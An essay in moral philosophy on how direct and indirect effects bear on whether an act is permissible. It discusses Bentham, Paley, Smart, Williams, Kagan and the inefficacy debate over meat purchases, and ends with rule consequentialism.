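# Direct and Indirect Effects in Judging Whether an Act Is Permissible

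## What makes an effect direct or indirect

Acts have effects, and those effects have further effects, often through other people and often long after the act. Moral philosophers disagree about how much these effects bear on whether an act is permissible, that is, not morally wrong. Consequentialists hold that only the goodness of an act's consequences, near and far, makes it right or wrong. Non-consequentialists hold that something else matters too, such as a rule against harming people, and some of them give near effects weight that they do not give remote ones. Courts and health services make similar distinctions for their own purposes. People on all sides use the words "direct" and "indirect" for the distinction, but they do not all mean the same thing by them.

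Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, gave an example in *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, a chapter of a treatise published in 1789. A man attacks a traveller on the road and takes his money. The traveller suffers first from fear of what the robber would do if he refused, and then from the loss. The traveller had meant to pay a creditor with part of the money and give another part to his son. Both go without, and he has to ask his own father to make up some of the difference. News of the robbery spreads through the neighbourhood and the newspapers, and people who use that road start to worry, with some reason, because one robbery makes others more likely.

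Bentham called the harm an act does to people one could name ("assignable" people, in his term) its primary mischief. This has an original branch, which is what the victim himself suffers, and a derivative branch, which is what the creditor, the son and the father suffer as a result. The secondary mischief falls on people nobody could list in advance. It consists of alarm, the pain of expecting to be next, and danger, the actual chance of being next. Either can exist without the other. A false report can alarm a district where nobody plans a robbery, and people in a district may not know that a robbery is about to happen there.

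He explained carefully how one robbery could help to cause another. The first robbery sets an example, which may give someone the idea of robbing and the belief that it is easy. It doesn't give anyone a motive, since a robber acts for his own loot and gains nothing from an earlier robber's. But it may also weaken the restraints on a tempted man, because each robber who goes unpunished makes punishment look less certain, and each robber who shows no shame makes public indignation look less formidable.

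Bentham thought the secondary effects of an act can be opposite in value to the primary ones and outweigh them. He thought this happens when punishment is properly applied, because the pain falls on one offender and the alarm keeps others from offending. In a footnote he added a third order of consequences, in which people change how they act. For example, a long run of robberies can destroy the habit of work among people who expect to lose what they earn.

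### Five meanings of "direct"

Bentham distinguished primary from secondary mischief by whether one could name the sufferers. Most people mean something else by "direct", usually one of five things.

On the simplest account, an effect is direct when few causal links separate it from the act. The traveller's loss follows at once, while the alarm depends on people spreading and hearing a report. Directness in this sense is a matter of degree, so any cut-off needs a justification.

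In a second sense, an effect is direct if no other person's free choice comes between it and the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry gives the example of someone who gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the handles happens to remind the friend of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him. She would not have killed him if the present had been spoons. Most people, and the law, would still count her act, and not the gift, as the cause of the death. The entry extends the point to coincidence, so if she had slipped and fallen on the knives, the gift would not count as the cause of that death either. A consequentialist could build a theory that counts only consequences that are proximate in this sense, although the entry reports no known example of one.

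"Direct" can also mean intended, either as the agent's end or as a means to it. Some documents of the Catholic Church use the word this way. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, defend the distinction but prefer to speak of what the agent intends and what the agent accepts as a side effect. For example, a boy who spends his lunch money on a toy plane may know that he will be hungry all afternoon, but his hunger is a side effect because it is not part of his plan. Feelings do not determine what someone intends. A spy who kills a house guest to keep her quiet intends her death, even if he retches with disgust as he does it. Company directors might shut a production line for retooling in January instead of May to stop a union from forming, and welcome the small financial gain that the earlier date also brings. They do not intend the gain if it was never among their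 reasons.

Bentham drew nearly the same line in another chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, using the death of King William II as his example. If Walter Tyrrel shot at a stag, seeing that he was as likely to hit the king, then the king's death was "obliquely" intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, or in order to plunder the body, it was "directly" intentional. Bentham counted the foreseen death in the stag case as intentional in a secondary way, whereas Finnis and his co-authors say that Tyrrel would not intend it at all. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect though wrong as a means, so it needs some version of this distinction.

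In a fourth sense, an effect is direct if the agent could have foreseen it when acting. Foreseeability has little to do with distance. For example, a robber can easily predict that travellers will be frightened but would struggle to predict that the victim's father will pay a bill.

Finally, an effect may be direct because it falls on the person acted upon. Bentham's original branch, unlike his derivative branch, is direct in this sense. A health service uses the same sense if it counts a treatment's benefits to the patient but not to the patient's family.

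Sorted by these five meanings, the effects of the robbery come out as follows ("yes" means direct).

| Effect of the robbery | Few causal links | No one else's free choice between | Intended | Foreseeable | Falls on the person acted upon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's fear during the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means | Yes | Yes |
| The victim's distress at the loss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
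| The creditor goes unpaid | Nearly | Yes, if the victim cannot pay | No | In outline | No |
| Travellers take alarm | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same man robs again | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Other men follow his example | No | No | No | As a chance | No |

Only the fear is direct in every sense, because the robber uses it to get the money. The distress that comes a minute later is of no use to him, so it is a side effect in the sense based on intention, although it is as close to the act as an effect can be. If he instead attacked travellers to scare trade off the road, he would intend the alarm, even though it would be just as many causal steps away as before. Anyone who claims that direct effects are enough to settle whether an act is permissible therefore needs to say which sense of "direct" they mean.

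### Where the act stops

All five meanings require separating an act from its effects, but where the boundary falls depends on how the act is described. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because a speaker can squeeze an act down to a movement or stretch it to include the movement's results. In Feinberg's example, retold by Fockner (2013) in *What is the accordion effect?*, Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. One can say that opening the door caused the death, that startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed him. The first two descriptions treat the death as an effect of the act, and the third includes it in the act.

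The accordion effect has limits. Feinberg thought it needed a suitable verb, and English has "kill" for "cause a death" but no such verb for "cause an accident". It also tends to fail where a second person acts. For example, getting someone to move his finger is not moving his finger. Donald Davidson, whose version most philosophers now discuss, dropped the requirement of a verb and held that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Fockner thinks Davidson's version is a way to build consequences into the description of an act, while Feinberg's is a way to find the causal claim implicit in a sentence like "Peter killed Paul".

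Two works challenge the idea that we can freely choose how to describe an act. *Agents and Their Actions* denies that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two are typically the same action. If that is right, John's firing and his killing are separate actions, and we still have to say which one we are judging. A 1985 dissertation, *Consequences and Privileged Act Descriptions*, goes further and argues that an act has a consequence only under a description that can explain that consequence. Nobody would ordinarily say that John tensed his finger and that, as a consequence, Mary became a widow. This observation about speech is fair, but it is weaker evidence about morality, since Mary would not have been a widow if John had kept his finger still.

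The accordion effect makes it harder to judge whether an act is permissible, because people can describe the act narrowly to exclude an effect they want to ignore, or broadly to include one they want to count. Finnis and his co-authors propose to fix the description by what the agent actually decided to do. On their account, a farmer who castrates calves to make them fat and docile is not sterilising them, even though an observer would say he is, because sterility does not serve his purpose. They also show that a side effect need not come after the act. A woman with a bad stutter who testifies for her brother stutters on every word, but stuttering is no part of what she is trying to do. Their rule prevents speakers from choosing whichever description suits them. But it also means that two farmers who make the same cut on the same animal may be doing different things, and an observer cannot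 tell which without knowing their reasons.

### Permissible, blameworthy, punishable

Whether an act was permissible, whether its agent deserves blame, and whether anyone should punish the agent are separate questions, and indirect effects may bear on them differently. In one of Bentham's cases, a workman shoves a bricklayer off a building and the bricklayer lands on a passer-by. The passer-by is hurt, but nobody has any reason to fear the bricklayer in future. In another, a groom takes a corner at full pace and rides someone down. This causes some alarm, in proportion to how careless the groom was. Bentham thus took the agent's state of mind into account through its effect on what other people have to fear.

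Finnis and his co-authors discuss a similar case. A man who is woozy after a party drives home to save the cab fare and runs somebody down. They hold him responsible even though he did not intend it, because he ought to have taken the risk into account. If he had been driving his hostess to hospital after she had a heart attack, taking the same risk in the same condition might well have been reasonable. They also accept that a person whose capacity for judgment is limited can do a wrong kind of act and still be a good person.

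Punishment has effects of its own to consider. Bentham thought it out of place where it would be groundless, ineffective, unprofitable or needless, and a wrong act could fall under any of the last three. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill held that failing to do the most good is wrong only when the agent is liable to punishment for the failure. Someone who gives too little to charity may then fall short of what he ought to do without doing wrong.

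### The outcome and the evidence

A further difficulty is that an act's outcome can depend on luck. In an example from the same encyclopedia, Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home, reasonably thinking it will help. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If the actual outcome determines whether an act is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and call it blameless wrongdoing. Others find this conclusion absurd and judge an act by what the agent foresaw or could have foreseen, or by what was likely.

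An act's likely, foreseeable, foreseen and intended consequences can also differ. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he is not paying attention, and they fall ill. He did wrong if foreseeable consequences count, but not if only foreseen ones do. His wife Carol notices the rot and serves the meat anyway, hoping for the best. She did wrong if foreseeable or foreseen consequences count, but not if only intended ones do. Their son Don, who knows nothing about food, gives some to his little sister. Illness was likely, but Don could not have foreseen it, so he did wrong if likely consequences count, but not if only foreseeable ones do.

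The usual way to judge by likelihood is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that getting the teenager home safely is worth 10, that a fatal crash is worth −10,000, and that the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000. The expected value of the ticket is

0.99999 × 10 + 0.00001 × (−10,000) = 9.9999 − 0.1 ≈ 9.9.

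If leaving the teenager on the street had a lower expected value, buying the ticket was right on the evidence, and the crash does not change that. The calculation weights remote effects by their probability, just as it does near ones, provided someone can estimate that probability.

Bentham made a somewhat similar argument about a man who does not pay his share of a tax. The default has no identifiable victim and alarms nobody. The harm is also uncertain, because the collector might have pocketed the money, or the judge and the soldier it was meant to pay might not have done their duty. Bentham replied that under any tolerable government most of the money reaches its destination, so withholding it is harmful unless one is certain that it would have gone astray. A harder objection is that the same services might have been provided without one man's small sum. Bentham answered that the state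 would collapse if everyone stopped paying. This is a different kind of argument, because one man's default does not make everyone default, and an expected-value calculation would need the chance that his own sum makes a difference. Bentham's answer is closer to what his contemporary William Paley called the general consequence, the harm of breaking a useful general rule rather than the harm of the single act.

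Indirect consequentialism judges an act by the consequences of something other than the act, such as the motive behind it or a rule that covers it. The word "indirect" in the name does not refer to indirect effects. A rule consequentialist, for instance, condemns a theft because general acceptance of a rule permitting theft would have bad results, whatever this particular theft leads to. A direct consequentialist about acts judges an act by its own consequences. The classical utilitarians, whom the encyclopedia classifies as direct consequentialists, counted every effect of an act. For a robbery, these would include later robberies that strangers might commit years afterward because they read about it in a newspaper.

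## The view that every effect counts

Consequentialists give an effect the same weight whether it comes early or late, and however many steps lead to it. Of the five senses of "direct", only foreseeability can affect their verdict, and only for those who judge an act by its likely results. In *Shelly Kagan on Considering the Full Result*, an extract from his textbook *Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1998) compares an act that does a little good at once and nothing afterwards with an act that does nothing at once but a lot of good in the end. The second act has better results, and the delay does not count against it.

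This view judges an act by comparing how the world went with how it would have gone if the agent had acted otherwise. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines running a factory that releases poisonous waste into a stream. A girl in a village downstream drinks the water and dies. If the world would have gone better had he got rid of the waste safely, the act was wrong. Kagan notes that some people use "result" only for what an act directly causes, and he says that consequentialists have no special interest in results of that kind. The comparison would come out the same if the poison had taken ten years to reach the girl, or if somebody else had carried the water to her.

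In *Utilitarianism*, Smart and Williams (1973) debate the form of consequentialism concerned with happiness. J. J. C. Smart, who defends it, argues for treating late harms like early ones and calls people who care less about later generations "temporally parochial". To the objection that future people will only probably exist, he replies by asking whether the objector would test bombs on a strange island without considering that people probably lived there.

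This argument shows that a late harm is as bad as an early one, but not that whoever set the harm in motion acted wrongly. As Smart pointed out, someone can agree that an act would have better consequences overall and still think it wrong because it breaks a promise. To conclude from an act's bad results that it was wrong, consequentialists also need their claim that only the goodness of the results matters.

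### Punishment and an unpaid tax

Bentham's discussion of punishment raises a problem for the view that only near effects count. Judged by its near effects alone, a prison sentence looks much like a kidnapping, since both take away someone's liberty against his will. *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act* distinguishes punishment from crime by their remote effects. A robbery alarms everyone who uses the road, while a prison sentence alarms, and so restrains, only people tempted to offend. On this account, whenever punishment is permissible, its remote effects make it so.

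Someone who believes in desert will answer that a thief deserves his sentence whatever happens afterwards. But desert is not an effect, so anyone who gives this answer also gives up the idea that direct effects determine whether an act is permissible.

The unpaid tax is the opposite case, because there is almost no near harm to see. The money does good only if every official who handles it or is paid from it does his part, in what Bentham called a connected chain of duties. A long chain therefore lowers the expected harm, but only by lowering the chance that the harm happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that £100 of tax buys £100 worth of protection if it gets through, and that each of three officials does his part nine times in ten. The expected loss from not paying is

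0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × £100 = £72.90.

A fourth official would bring it down to £65.61. The calculation makes no further deduction for the number of steps.

Bentham added that when an unpaid tax does cause harm, the harm seems to come from another source, such as a legislator who imposes a new tax to make up the shortfall or an enemy who exploits a weak defence to invade. He admitted that nobody could say how severe or lasting the harm would be, but he thought its extent immense.

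### One purchase in a thousand

The weakest point in Bentham's argument was that the state would hardly miss one man's contribution. Kagan thinks cases like this should worry consequentialists more than the usual objections do. The usual objection describes an act that has good results but seems wrong, and a consequentialist can insist that the act is right. In these cases the acts seem wrong because of their combined results, yet no single act seems to change those results. Kagan imagines thousands of factories, each of which adds at most one molecule of a toxin to anyone's lungs, and a fishing village where dozens of people each take one extra fish and the stock collapses.

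One way out would be to divide the total harm by the number of people involved and charge each with a share. Kagan rejects this, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't mean that one's own act made any difference. His own answer for purchases, which the philosophers Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross also gave, is that a few of them cross a threshold. Suppose a shop orders another 1,000 chickens each time it has sold 1,000, and a shopper has no idea where in the count her purchase falls. The expected number of extra chickens is

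(1/1,000) × 1,000 + (999/1,000) × 0 = 1.

This is the same expected effect as if she had ordered one chicken straight from the farm, because the size of the batch cancels out. In Norcross's version, people eat 25 chickens a year each and the industry reacts only when 10,000 of them stop. One person who stops has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number that person would have eaten. If a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the diner gains by eating it, the purchase has negative expected value, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

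In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) accepts that there are thresholds but disputes the chance of crossing one. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that hers is not the 18,001st sale. Her chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts is far below 1 in 5,000, so her expected effect on production is close to zero. The chance depends mostly on how far current sales are from the threshold, which the simple argument leaves out. In the shop example, if spare stock cut the shopper's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), her expected effect would fall from one chicken to a hundredth of one.

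Budolfson thinks real supply chains have slack of this sort at every stage. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, so a one-cent change in the feedlot price hardly alters the size of the herd. He adds that this is awkward for the utilitarian, because if waste makes each purchase harmless, producers could make their meat unobjectionable to buy by breeding and wasting even more animals.

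The fullest reply starts from large numbers. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use an empirical estimate that each extra chicken people buy leads to about 0.76 extra chickens produced. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price and other shoppers then buy less. So a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, would lead to about 760,000 more chickens. But the expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of the expected effects of the first, the second, the third and so on:

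e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ = 760,000.

The average is 0.76, so if some purchases have almost no expected effect, others must have an expected effect above 0.76. A typical shopper has no reason to think that her purchase is one of the unusually harmless ones. The three philosophers accept that a shop assistant who knows the store's ordering policy might have such a reason. They also argue that uncertainty about how much other people are buying pulls the expected effect of one purchase towards the average.

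Isaacs and colleagues test this on a case that Andrew Chignell devised to support the objection. A fast-food chain has ordered a million chickens every month for ten years, and it will cut the order only if sandwich sales drop below a set figure. They still calculate an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens for every twenty sandwiches, the number made from one chicken. At that rate, the sandwiches are not worth it if the harm to a chicken is more than about twelve times the benefit of eating all twenty. They concede that a longer record without a change, such as a hundred years, would strengthen the objection.

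The reply works for shoppers who know little about the shop, because its second step depends on their ignorance. If two people buy the same chicken from the same shelf but only one knows the stock figures, their purchases can have different expected effects. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman 2018) also defends the effect of individual choices on economic grounds. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, by contrast, calls the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism* (Schwarz 2025) proposes the weaker claim that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. On that view, buying the chicken could be permissible even if it isn't the best thing to do.

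A consequentialist might also accept Budolfson's odds and keep the theory. In his 2020 blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (Philosophy, et cetera), Richard Chappell argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one consequentialist needn't bother are equally reasons for thinking that consequentialists as a group needn't bother. If so, the theory has the same implication for the individual and the group, and it does not defeat itself, though many people will dislike the verdict. Everyone in this dispute counts the effect on the chicken, even though it is several steps removed from the purchase, but they disagree about how probable that effect is.

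### George and Jim

Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism went wrong even where an act's results are clear. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George turns it down, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

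Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty inhabitants as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let Jim, as a guest's privilege, shoot one of them himself. If Jim does, the others will go free, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

According to Williams, utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. He thought the answer about George was wrong. He thought the answer about Jim was probably right, but that it was not obvious and that one could not establish it by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

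A utilitarian who dislikes these verdicts may look for remote effects that would change them. Williams complained that utilitarians do this too easily, relying on guesses they would hardly accept if those guesses didn't lead to the respectable conclusion. One such guess is that a single lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth. A utilitarian could say that the presumption should favour the conventional course, but Williams replied that someone who does this is no longer judging the particular act by its consequences.

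Williams examined two of these remote effects, one of which is the agent's later distress. The shooting may haunt Jim for the rest of his life. But if he suffers because he thinks he did wrong, and he did right by the utilitarian calculation, then by utilitarian standards his remorse is mistaken and cannot show that the act was wrong. Even counted simply as suffering, his distress is small compared with the nineteen lives saved. George's distress would count for more, because less is at stake on the other side.

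Williams then argued that a consistent utilitarian should give feelings like these no weight. He imagined a small racial minority that does no particular harm but whose presence the prejudiced majority cannot stand. If the majority's discomfort counts like any other, the sum may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this by leaving out distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but that would also leave out Jim's remorse.

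The majority's distress at the minority's presence is a bigger difficulty for the view that every effect counts than the cases of George and Jim, because the distress is a real effect. A utilitarian who ignores it is excluding an effect for some reason other than its size or probability. If they count it, they have to rely on the minority's suffering being greater, which may not be true when the minority is small enough and the majority large enough.

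The other remote effect is precedent, the chance that people will copy the act. If shooting was the best thing Jim could do, anyone who copies him in the same situation also does the best thing. The precedent can do harm only if people follow it in a situation that differs in some important way. Williams accepted that people do make this mistake and that a utilitarian has to count the results. He asked only that the estimates be realistic. Hardly anybody will face Jim's choice, and George isn't prominent enough to set an example.

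After dealing with the remote effects, Williams turned to his main objection, which concerns integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. On the utilitarian view, that commitment is one satisfaction among many, and he should give it up because another man's zeal has changed which choice has the best total effects. Williams thought this cut people off from their convictions, and so from the source of their actions.

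Smart's essay came before Williams's, but it bears on the charge about convenient remote effects. H. J. McCloskey had described a sheriff who can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart first gave the kind of reply that Williams disliked: the truth might come out, and people would lose confidence in the law. McCloskey then supposed that the sheriff has excellent evidence that it won't come out. Smart stopped looking for remote effects and granted that a consistent utilitarian must say that the sheriff should frame the man. He was unhappy with this conclusion, but also with the alternative of letting hundreds of people die painfully. The case also shows an unwelcome consequence of Bentham's argument about punishment, because the deterrent effect of a sentence depends on people believing that the convict is guilty, whether or not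 he is.

In another example, a man promises someone dying on a desert island that he will give the dying man's hoard of gold to a jockey club. When he gets home, he gives it to a hospital that needs an X-ray machine. Smart thought the man was right to do so, and pointed out that nobody else knew of the promise, so breaking it could not weaken confidence in promises generally. His choice of example suggests that he was not inventing remote effects to protect conventional morality. Smart did appeal to remote effects when he argued against tyrants who kill millions for a future utopia. He thought the killing would brutalise those who ordered it and those who carried it out, which is a factual claim that historical evidence could support or undermine.

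### A standard and a method

Smart also distinguished between the standard for whether an act is right and the method people should use to choose their acts. A man about to save someone from drowning has no time to ask whether the person is a dangerous criminal. Another man has informally promised to take a job and then gets a better-paid offer. If he works out the consequences himself, he will probably underestimate the harm of breaking his word, so he may do better to follow the ordinary rule of keeping promises.

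Since the nineteenth century, utilitarians have distinguished the standard for judging an act from the way a person should decide what to do. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, quotes John Austin's remark that no sound utilitarian ever thought that a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal". Pettit also judges ways of deciding by their expected results. If calculating leads to worse results than acting from affection or habit, then by the theory's own standard people should not calculate.

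Williams doubted that the standard and the method could be separated in this way. He argued that a utilitarian cares which act is right because somebody has to decide what to do, so a theory of right acts amounts to a theory of what to think about when deciding. He compared Smart's rules of thumb to a company's practice of letting small billing errors through because checking for them would cost more than the errors do. But once someone has noticed an error, the company has already paid for the check and has no reason to let the error stand. So a utilitarian who follows a rule has to keep watching for exceptions, and then cannot be as spontaneous as Smart wanted.

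The first part of this argument claims too much, because people can also use a standard to choose their habits beforehand and to review them afterwards. A hospital can work out which triage rule saves the most lives and still want its nurses to apply the rule without recalculating at each bedside. The second part is right about someone who already sees that his case is an exception. Smart agreed, and called keeping to the rule even then "rule worship".

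A consequentialist can let people judge by direct, or near, effects as a rule of thumb. Smart thought this would usually work because remote effects tend to fade like ripples on a pond or cancel one another out, though he admitted that he could not prove this. The problem now called cluelessness starts from doubts about that assumption. The rule works only when near effects are a fair guide to the total effects, and for punishment and taxes they are a poor one. Smart himself made an exception for a statesman considering a nuclear war with even a small chance of destroying the human race, who would have to take into account effects perhaps millions of years away.

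## The view that an act answers for the practice it belongs to

Smart called it rule worship to keep a rule when one can see that breaking it would do more good. William Paley had argued in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) that such cases are much rarer than they look. He thought that the harm we count against an act must include the harm that would follow if everyone were permitted to do the same.

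Paley was a clergyman who had lectured on moral philosophy at Cambridge. According to Le Mahieu (2002), in *Paley's Moral Philosophy*, the university made Paley's book part of its curriculum, and it shaped the political thinking of England's intellectual elite well into the nineteenth century. Paley believed that God wants people to be happy, and that we can therefore learn God's will by asking whether an act tends to increase or reduce happiness. "Whatever is expedient is right," he wrote. Le Mahieu explains that by "expedient" he meant suited to that purpose, not merely convenient. Paley gave remote effects the same weight as near ones, writing that in computing consequences "it makes no difference in what way or at what ...".

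### The rich tyrant

Paley himself raised the obvious objection that if usefulness makes acts right, then murder, theft and bribery are sometimes right. Killing a rich landowner who uses his fortune to corrupt and oppress everyone around him would apparently be useful if his heir is wise and generous. So would robbing a miser to feed half a dozen poor families, or bribing one's way into Parliament to do good there.

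Paley replied that these acts are not useful after all, because an act can have two kinds of bad consequence. The particular consequence is the mischief that the single act "directly and immediately occasions". For the landowner, this is his fright and pain, the loss of his life, and the grief of his family and dependants. Paley thought life was as valuable to a bad man as to a good one. "Directly" here includes harms that result from other harms, since the dependants suffer only because the landowner has died. The general consequence is the breach of a rule that everyone needs, here the rule that only public authority may put a man to death for his crimes. Paley thought the general consequence was more important and outweighed any good the killing did.

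Paley argues for the rule from consistency. We cannot permit one act and forbid another without showing a difference between them. The assassin killed the landowner because he thought him better out of the way. If we accept that excuse from him, we must accept it from everyone who kills for the same reason, and then each person's life depends on whether some neighbour thinks him harmful or useless. That would be disastrous, so we must forbid all such killings, including this one. Paley thought that God needs general rules as much as a magistrate does. If God punished one act and rewarded another exactly like it, reward and punishment would be as unpredictable as a thunderbolt or a winning lottery ticket, and nobody could guide his conduct by them.

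Paley listed other crimes whose particular consequences are small.

| Act | Particular consequence | General consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a false coin | Someone loses a guinea or half a guinea | Money goes out of use |
| Burgling an empty house | The owner loses some candlesticks or spoons | Nobody can leave a house empty |
| Stealing a sheep | The owner loses the value of the sheep | Nobody can keep sheep or supply the market |
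| Smuggling | The treasury loses too little to calculate | A whole branch of revenue disappears |
| A captured officer breaks his parole | The captors lose one prisoner | Captors stop releasing prisoners on their word |

### Secrecy, and the guilt of a thousand

Paley said that the general consequence of an act lies in the example it sets. An undiscovered act sets no example, so that part of its guilt seems to disappear. Paley discussed such a case, in which a man kills himself so discreetly that nobody suspects it.

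He replied that people who argue like this are proposing a general rule of their own, that secrecy justifies any act. If we accepted that rule, people would be "disappearing perpetually". He also asked his readers to consider whether Scripture teaches that God will bring the most secret acts to light at the Last Judgment. If so, those acts will become examples then, and God must treat them as if they had been detected at once.

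The reply about disappearances works only if the question was already which rules we should permit people to act on. A man who kills in secret does not announce a rule that secrecy justifies killing, or lead anyone else to accept one. The rule would do harm if people adopted it, but that is a reason against adopting it, and no one has. The appeal to the Last Judgment does refer to a real future event, but an example set on that day comes too late to tempt anybody, and the reply does not help readers who don't share Paley's religion.

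A. C. Ewing, in *What would happen if everybody acted like me*, reached Paley's conclusion without the theology. His example is a taxpayer who argues that paying would cost him something and do no appreciable good to anyone. Ewing granted that the taxpayer could avoid setting a bad example by keeping quiet, and that he might be right about the effects of his single payment. He thought the argument fails anyway, because if we accepted it in one case we would have to accept it in all. Ewing thus relied on treating like cases alike, rather than on the claim, which Bentham had tried to defend, that the evasion has bad effects.

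The other objection Paley considered is that if people commit a thousand such acts under a general permission, it seems unfair to charge one act with the mischief of the whole thousand. He answered that the reason for prohibiting and punishing an act, which we may call its guilt, is always in proportion to the whole mischief that would come from tolerating acts of that sort.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with this as a measure of guilt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand coiners between them destroy a currency, at a cost of £1 million. If we charge each of them with the whole loss, the charges come to

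1,000 × £1 million = £1 billion,

which is a thousand times the harm that occurred. If only one man passes a false coin and the currency survives, he still answers for £1 million, although his victim lost a guinea. The prospect of losing the currency is a good reason to have a law against coining, but it doesn't show that this man did that much harm.

Paley thought that the courts supported his view, because a housebreaker received the same punishment whether he took five pounds or fifty. But a court might also punish both thefts alike because a simple rule is easier to apply. Judging an act by the harm of the whole practice also supports very harsh penalties. Le Mahieu reports that Paley defended the death penalty for stealing horses and sheep, arguing that it frightened potential thieves, while noting that juries rarely enforced it. Someone who weighs the penalty against the ruin of all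 sheep farming will find it easier to accept than someone who weighs it against the loss of one sheep.

Paley also replied to the man who thinks his crime is too small to matter to the public. He said that the man himself is equally small, so punishing or destroying him takes very little from the sum of happiness. This reply is partly fair, but it would equally justify destroying an innocent man.

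### An argument about rules

The general consequence is usually not an effect of the act. In the case of the landowner, Paley defined it as the violation of a rule. The killing causes the family's grief, but it doesn't cause the violation, because killing a man without public authority is itself breaking the rule. A little later, Paley told his readers to estimate the general consequence by asking what would happen if people generally had permission to do the same. Those results would be effects of the permission, which the assassin cannot grant. By either definition, the general consequence is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of the killing in any of the five senses.

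Some killings encourage others, and an open assassination spreads fear. These are real effects, like the alarm and danger Bentham described, and a consequentialist weighs them by their actual probability. They are smaller when the act is secret or unlikely to be copied, whereas Paley's general consequence stays the same.

Paley's argument makes more sense as one about rules. We ask which rules would make people happiest if everyone lived under them, and then judge the act by those rules. Paley came close to this when he wrote that a moral rule is binding only because it is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) quotes a clearer statement by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we frame the rule for the good of mankind, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the ...". On this reading, Paley should have admitted that killing the landowner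 might be useful and said that it was still wrong.

John Stuart Mill disliked Paley's version. In an early essay on Bentham, collected in *Essays on Ethics, Religion and Society*, he denied that valuing happiness commits anyone to Paley's "doctrine of expediency", which judges an act solely by the probable consequences if acts of its kind became general. Yet in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he said something similar about acts that we avoid on moral grounds although they might do good in the particular case. We are obliged to avoid them, he wrote, because they belong to a class of acts that would be harmful if generally practised. In an 1872 letter to the logician John Venn, he explained how the two ideas might fit together. The right test, he wrote, is the consequences of the particular act, but asking what would happen if everyone did the same is usually the only way to discover them. Paley's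 question is then a source of evidence about an act's effects, and it will mislead us when we know, as the taxpayer does, that few people will do the same.

In *Paley Not a Moralist*, Coleridge held that reckoning by average consequences belongs to political economy, not morality, and that ethics is concerned with the will from which an act comes, not the outward deed. Paley had already judged acts separately from the people who do them. He judged whether giving to beggars is right by its tendency to help or harm the public, and whether a generous man is virtuous by whether he gave out of charity or to show off. Coleridge's view would make the direct effects of an act as irrelevant as the remote ones, so it doesn't help someone who thinks that the landowner's death matters but the breach of a rule doesn't.

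This view also needs a way to decide what counts as the same sort of act, because the effects of permitting the assassin's act generally depend on how it is described. Permitting people to kill anyone they think harmful would be a disaster, but permitting them to secretly kill an oppressor whose heir is known to be generous might do good. Paley described the act by the assassin's motive, which is reasonable because people act on what they believe, and many would too easily believe that someone is harmful. But he gave no general method for choosing the description, so the accordion effect also arises for rules.

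### Rule consequentialism and the charge of collapse

The modern version of Paley's argument is rule consequentialism. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, defines it as the view that an act is wrong if and only if, and because, it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would have the greatest expected value. To internalise a rule is to know it and be disposed to follow it. Smart would allow rules as a method of choosing what to do, while Hooker also makes them the standard of right and wrong.

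The difficulty about sorts of act becomes an objection to rule consequentialism. Suppose that in some case stealing would do slightly more good than not stealing. The rule "don't steal" would seem to have better consequences if it made an exception for that case. Making an exception for every such case would turn the rule into "don't steal except when stealing does the most good". Rule consequentialism would then require exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires, and its appeal to rules would serve no purpose.

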